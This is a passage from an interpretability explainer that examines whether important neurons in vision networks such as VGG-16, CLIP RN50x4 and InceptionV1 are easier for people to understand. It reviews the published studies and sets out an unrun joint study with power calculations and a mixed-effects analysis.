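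Colin and colleagues found signs that this matters in practice. They measured how closely each CRAFT direction lined up with a single neuron, on a scale from 0 (all neurons involved equally) to 1 (only one neuron involved). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's directions are spread over more neurons. The two networks were about equally easy to understand when people judged neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead by 3.6 points when they judged directions. In the revised paper, the researchers conclude that comparing networks by their neurons alone can be misleading, and note that VGG16 had scored slightly higher than ResNet50 on Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic measure (89.3% to 87.4%).

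CRAFT found these directions using the top images of one neuron at a time, so we don't know how clear or important the directions would be if it factorized the whole layer.

### Dimensions of similarity in VGG-16

Another way to avoid treating neurons as the unit of analysis is to ask which properties of two images determine how similar a network's responses to them are. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) tests VGG-16 on a task from psychology in which participants pick the odd one out of three pictures. The paper uses 24,102 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each set of three photographs, it computes the dot product of every pair's activations in the layer before the output. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining photograph is the odd one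 out.

From 20 million such choices, they derived 70 dimensions that together predict the network's choices. Each photograph has a weight of zero or more on every dimension, and most of its weights are small. They derived 68 dimensions in the same way from 4.7 million human choices. Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions by looking at the photographs with the largest weights, and two independent experts classified each dimension in both sets as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear.

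Most of VGG-16's dimensions made sense to the experts. Only six of the 70 were unclear, compared with five of the 68 human ones, although the network's dimensions were less interpretable overall. The two sets differed more in the kind of property they captured. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, such as being related to food or technology, while the network's were mostly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed. The experts found the same visual bias in four other networks. Much of what shapes VGG-16's similarities is understandable in this sense, but it often isn't what a person would look for.

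The weight of a dimension is its share in predicting similarity, which is different from its effect on a class score. Suppose three photographs have activations $A=(1,1)$, $B=(1,0)$ and $C=(0,2)$ on two neurons. The summed products of their activations are 1 for $A$ and $B$, 2 for $A$ and $C$, and 0 for $B$ and $C$, so $A$ and $C$ are the most similar pair and $B$ is the odd one out. If we multiply the first neuron's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the classifier's outputs stay the same. But the sum for $A$ and $B$ is now 100, so $C$ becomes the odd one out. A dimension can therefore have more influence on the similarity choices without any change in its effect on the class scores.

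Only six dimensions are unclear, so any comparison between their weight and that of the rest would also depend on very few cases. To test whether unclear dimensions matter more to classification, researchers would have to remove comparable amounts of both kinds from the layer and measure the effect on the logits.

The study also shows that a dimension can be less clear than its label suggests. Mahner and colleagues used a linear model to predict the dimensions from the layer's activations, then generated images that scored highly on a chosen dimension. These images matched the labels well, as did heatmaps marking the relevant parts of photographs. But a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the properties people had in mind. A dimension can look like a category at its highest values but behave differently across the full range of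 images, just as a description of a neuron can fit the images that activate it most but few of the others.

### Ten CLIP neurons and a combined score

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis written at Harvard's Kreiman Lab, comes closest to measuring both properties on individual neurons. It evaluates ten neurons from a layer of 2,560 in RN50x4, a convolutional version of CLIP. Each neuron has an associated concept, such as fire or puppies, and receives four scores between 0 and 1:

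- *Selectivity* ($S$) measures how well the neuron's activation separates clean images of the concept from other images.
- *Causal impact* ($C$) measures how far CLIP's output, a list of 640 numbers called an embedding, moves when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- *Robustness* ($R$) measures how stable the activation is when noise, shuffling or an adversarial attack alters an image in which people can still recognize the concept.
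- *Human consistency* ($H$) is the share of strongly activating images in which people recognized the concept. These include synthesized images.

The causal score starts from

$$C_{\text{raw}}=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\lVert E_0(x)-E(x)\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert}+\frac{\lVert E_2(x)-E(x)\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert}\right]$$

where $E(x)$ is the normal embedding of an image of the concept, and $E_0(x)$ and $E_2(x)$ are the embeddings with the neuron at zero and at double strength. This measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a neuron that makes an image of fire look more like fire to CLIP can score the same as one that makes it look less like fire.

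The overall score, InterpScore, is the plain average of the four. Selectivity was between 0.999 and 1.000 for every neuron, so the table leaves it out:

| Concept | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Raised hand | 0.177 | 0.234 | 0.840 | 0.563 |
| Trump | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Sailboat | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |
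| Droplets | 0.157 | 0.313 | 0.634 | 0.526 |
| Mushrooms | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Australia | 0.102 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.436 |
| Puppies | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

The correlation between causal impact and human consistency is −0.196. With only ten neurons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship, a moderate positive one or none. All ten neurons were chosen for high selectivity, so the sample includes none that lack an obvious concept and can't show whether important neurons are more interpretable than the rest.

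Human consistency is a doubtful measure of understanding. Participants named what they saw in an image and didn't have to predict what the neuron would do. They recognized the concept in about 95% of clean photographs, so the low score for puppies probably doesn't mean that people had trouble recognizing them. The synthesized images are a more likely cause, since people rarely recognize the concept in these. If 90 ordinary images and 10 synthesized ones activate a neuron strongly enough to count, and people recognize the concept in 90% of the ordinary images and none of the synthesized ones, the score is 0.81. With 10 of each, it is 0.45, even though people recognize each kind as well as before.

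Bocini argues that the combined score is more informative than selectivity alone. To avoid circularity, he tests this by averaging the three scores other than human consistency. He reports that this average has a rank correlation of 0.33 with human consistency and explains about 20% more of its variance than selectivity does. The reported correlation isn't significant (p = 0.35), and the scores in the table instead give a rank correlation of about 0.09, with the average explaining less than 1% of the variance in human consistency. Bocini also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the scores in the table give about 0.02.

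The four scores that make up InterpScore also affect it unequally, despite their equal weights. Selectivity is practically constant, causal impact varies little and human consistency varies a lot, so differences in InterpScore mostly reflect human consistency. Over the ten neurons, InterpScore has a correlation of 0.86 with human consistency and only 0.01 with causal impact. Ranking these neurons by InterpScore therefore does almost nothing to identify which ones CLIP depends on.

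The Trump and sailboat neurons both have an InterpScore of 0.533, but the Trump neuron has about twice the causal impact and a much lower human consistency score. Averaging the two measures hides the difference that a study of importance and interpretability would need to examine.

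## Designing a joint test on InceptionV1

A joint study would measure importance and human accuracy on the same InceptionV1 neurons. The illustrative design below, which nobody has run, uses 108 participants and 144 neurons, 16 from each of the nine mixed layers.

### Steps of the study

1. Fix one trained network. The Lucid copy is a good choice because the first human tests used it. Check that a few well-known neurons, such as the curve detectors, respond as published.
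2. Compute every neuron's conductance for the logit of the correct class on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, five per class. Take absolute values before averaging over images.
3. Rank the neurons within each layer by conductance. Separate the top 10%, divide the rest into three equal bands, and draw four neurons at random from each of the four groups.
4. Ablate each of the 144 neurons on the other 45,000 validation images, replacing its activation with its average on the first 5,000. Record the average absolute change in the correct class's logit. This takes about 6.5 million partial runs.
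5. Prepare ten forced-choice trials per neuron from ImageNet's training images. In each trial, both queries show the same class of object.
6. Collect three answers per trial, each from a different person, which gives 30 answers per neuron. Each participant does 40 trials and never sees the same neuron twice.

The study needs both importance measures because they can disagree about neurons that back each other up.

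An average over all classes hides neurons that are vital to only one class, so a second analysis could use the class that each neuron affects most. To avoid picking that class by chance, the researchers would choose it using half of the ablation images and measure the effect on the other half.

Matching the queries makes the trials harder. For the hypothetical stripes neuron, one query might show a zebra's flank close up and the other a zebra far away. A participant who had only noticed that the references show zebras would have to guess. For some neurons, though, two photographs of the same class may produce almost the same activation. The researchers should set a minimum difference in activation in advance and report how many neurons they excluded from each importance band, since uneven exclusions could bias the comparison.

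The weak references need matching too, because participants can use them to find the answer by elimination. In their 2024 study, Colin and colleagues matched the references but not the queries. They also recorded how closely each trial's references matched, so the analysis could account for it.

### Confounds and remedies

Even a clear correlation between importance and accuracy could come from another property that affects both, most obviously depth. In the automatic scores that Zimmermann and colleagues computed for 835 networks, deeper layers and wider layers both tended to score higher. InceptionV1's layers generally become wider with depth, so a comparison across layers couldn't separate the effects of depth and width. Comparing neurons only with others in the same layer holds both constant.

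Activation frequency could also confound the comparison. A rarely active neuron has a small average effect, even if it is vital on a few images. If people found such neurons easier to understand, important neurons would seem harder to understand partly because they are active more often. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found no strong relationship between activation frequency and how easily people understand a neuron, so this is less of a concern. The analysis should still include activation frequency because it is easy to compute.

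Adjusting for activation strength needs more care. A strongly active neuron may produce clearer reference images, and ablating it removes a larger signal. But strong activation is also one of the ways a neuron becomes important, so adjusting for it removes part of what the study is meant to measure. The researchers should report the result with and without the adjustment. The unadjusted result shows whether important neurons are easier to understand, while the adjusted result shows whether they are easier to understand than less important neurons in the same layer that are equally active.

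Class selectivity could bias the result because people may recognize a neuron's preferred class without understanding the feature. Matched queries remove most of this bias, and including each neuron's selectivity in the analysis helps account for the rest.

The last confound comes from using the same photographs for both measurements. In Colin and colleagues' 2024 study, the 300 images used to measure a neuron's importance included the 150 from which its strong references came. If a neuron's top images happen to show large, centred objects, its feature is easy to see, and the images may also have high logits, which leaves more for an ablation to remove. The neuron could then score well on both measures because of its photographs. Using training images for the trials and a general set of validation images for importance prevents this.

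### How many neurons and how many trials

Human scores are noisy, and noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose that the neurons' true accuracies average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08. With $n$ answers per neuron, chance adds an average variance of

$$\frac{0.80-0.80^2-0.08^2}{n}=\frac{0.1536}{n}$$

The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between neurons:

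$$\text{reliability}=\frac{0.08^2}{0.08^2+0.1536/n}$$

For 30 answers, this is about 0.56. A true correlation of 0.40 between importance and accuracy would then appear as $0.40\times\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.30. To have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation $r$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the study needs approximately

$$N=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2+3$$

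neurons. The table uses correlations rounded to two decimal places:

| Answers per neuron | Reliability | Observed correlation | Neurons needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 85 | 2,550 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 59 | 5,900 |

Going from 30 to 100 answers per neuron more than doubles the total, so adding neurons increases it less than adding trials does. Ten answers per neuron would reduce the total further, but would provide little information about any individual neuron.

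Colin and colleagues also recommend testing more features rather than repeating trials, based on a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2. Random subsets of 60 neurons gave average scores that typically differed from the full result by about 0.006. When they kept all 80 neurons but used only one image and three trials for each, the scores varied by about 0.028. I don't think this supports their recommendation, because if dropping neurons reduces accuracy only slightly, that is a reason to test fewer of them. The two designs also used different numbers of answers, and the average score for 60 neurons is bound to be close to the average for the 80 they were drawn from.

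The calculation for InceptionV1 makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Participants are equally skilled, and all trials for a neuron are equally hard.
- The importance scores contain no error. If their reliability were 0.9, the 85 neurons would become about 96.
- The relationship is roughly linear, and the formula's normal approximation holds.
- The neurons are a simple random sample, with no adjustment for layer or other properties.

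The assumed spread of 0.08 is also a guess. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.82 for any prediction of the human scores. Squaring that gives a reliability of 0.67, which would reduce the number of neurons required to about 71. However, their figure covers several networks together, and their simulation started from observed scores whose spread already included some noise.

The illustrative study uses 144 neurons because its conditions are less favourable than those in the table. If matched queries lowered average accuracy to 0.70, the study would need about 99 neurons. Adjusting for nine layers and three other properties adds roughly 11, for a total of 110. The sample also over-represents the top band, which makes up 25% of the sample but only 10% of each layer. After the bands are weighted back to their true shares, the 144 neurons give about as much precision as a simple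 random sample of 129, which leaves some margin above 110 for exclusions.

### Analysing the answers

The study's 4,320 answers would not be independent evidence about importance, because all 30 answers for a neuron share the same importance score and answers from the same person depend on that person's skill. In the 80% example, ignoring the grouping by neuron would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.5.

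Mixed-effects regression accounts for both kinds of grouping. For participant $i$ and neuron $j$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 I_j+\gamma_{\ell(j)}+\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j+u_i+v_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of a correct answer, $I_j$ is the neuron's importance, $\gamma_{\ell(j)}$ is the effect of its layer, and $\mathbf{x}_j$ holds its activation frequency, activation strength and class selectivity. The random effects $u_i$ and $v_j$ account for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between neurons. The model estimates how much these effects vary instead of fitting a separate fixed effect for each participant and neuron.

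The coefficient of interest is $\beta_1$. Even a fairly strong correlation can mean a small practical difference in accuracy. If $I_j$ is measured in standard deviations, a true correlation of 0.40 in the 80% example corresponds to a $\beta_1$ of about 0.2, so a neuron one standard deviation above average in importance would have an accuracy of about 83% instead of 80%.

Colin and colleagues used this kind of regression in 2024 to compare neurons with CRAFT directions. Their model let the effect of the condition differ between units, which was possible because each neuron had a matching direction. In the joint study, each neuron has only one importance score, so the model can't estimate a separate effect of importance for each neuron. The researchers could add a term that lets the effect vary between participants.

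The 2024 study aimed for at least 60 participants per condition, citing the power analysis from the 2023 comparison. That analysis began with a pilot in which laboratory members judged neurons from GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet-50. The networks' average accuracies differed by 10 percentage points, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 15. Detecting such a difference with 95% power at the 1% level required 86 neurons per network. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this to 84 because 84 neurons with 30 answers each divide exactly into 63 sets of 40 trials.

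The figure of about 60 therefore comes from the number of answers needed to compare two networks, and it may not give enough power to detect a correlation between neurons. By the same arithmetic, the joint study needs $144\times30/40=108$ participants who pass the attention checks.

Participants who click at random pull every neuron's score towards 50%. The 2023 comparison included five obvious "catch" trials and required at least four correct answers. Someone guessing would pass 19% of the time. Requiring all five would reduce this to 3%, but someone who gets each catch trial right 95% of the time would then be excluded 23% of the time. It is better to keep the four-out-of-five rule and add other checks. Zimmermann and colleagues also rejected people who spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, took under 135 or over 2,500 seconds overall, or chose the same position in more than 90%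 of trials.

The researchers should set these rules before collecting data and never exclude anyone for low accuracy on the real trials. Only 57% of the trials in the 2023 data passed every check, so they might need to recruit about 190 people.

### Which results would count

The main test should be the effect of mean ablation within layers, with matched queries. The researchers would then check it against conductance and the adjusted models:

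| Result | Effect on the claim that important neurons are easier to understand |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with importance, by both measures and after adjustment | Supports it |
| Accuracy rises with importance only when layers are combined | Weakens it, since depth or width could explain the pattern |
| The link disappears after adjustment for activation strength | Supports a general link, but not one among equally active neurons |
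| The estimate is near zero, with a narrow confidence interval | Weakens it, and shows that any linear link is small |
| Accuracy falls as importance rises | Counts against it and supports the sceptical view |
| The confidence interval includes both no link and a substantial one | Leaves it undecided |
| Conductance and ablation give clearly different results | Leaves it undecided until researchers explain the difference |

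With 144 neurons, an observed correlation of zero would leave true correlations between about −0.25 and 0.25 plausible. This result would rule out a true correlation of 0.40 but not one of 0.20. Ruling out 0.20 would take more than 200 neurons, even if the observed correlation were zero.

A positive result would also not show that importance causes clarity. Training might produce simple features that are both useful and easy to recognize.

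### Reusing the published scores

Researchers could run a simpler version without recruiting anyone, by computing the importance of neurons that people have already been tested on. The public dataset *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) includes 84 GoogLeNet neurons according to the 2023 paper, or 96 according to the 2024 paper, with 30 answers each. The trials used training images, so measuring importance on validation images would keep the two sets of images separate.

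The first step would be to identify the right copy of the network. The 2023 paper reports 6.8 million parameters for GoogLeNet and the torchvision documentation reports 6.6 million, but these counts don't settle which copy is right. The dataset's images offer a better check. The strong query should activate its neuron more than the weak one in practically every trial if the copy is right, but only about half of the time if the copy was trained separately.

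The researcher should also count the answers for each neuron. Version 1.0 of the dataset lists more than 120,000 answers, of which more than 69,000 passed the quality checks, while the paper reports 133,310 and 76,000. Some GoogLeNet neurons may therefore have fewer than 30 usable answers in that version.

If all 84 neurons have complete data, the reanalysis would have about a 75% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 after adjusting for layer, under the same assumptions as before. It could provide the first direct estimate for InceptionV1. It couldn't replace the new study, because a random sample of 84 includes only about eight neurons from the top tenth by importance, and the queries weren't matched for object class. Without that matching, a positive correlation might mean that people recognize the classes that important neurons respond to most strongly.

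The machine interpretability score could extend the analysis to every neuron, provided its errors are unrelated to importance. The web page *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* plots machine and human scores for every neuron in the dataset, so researchers can look for neurons whose two scores differ.

Researchers could also compare the importance of the 42 GoogLeNet neurons with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, since tests confirmed that people find the first group easier to interpret. Choosing extreme groups makes a link easier to detect but exaggerates its size. If the two groups come mostly from different layers, researchers would also need to match the neurons by depth.
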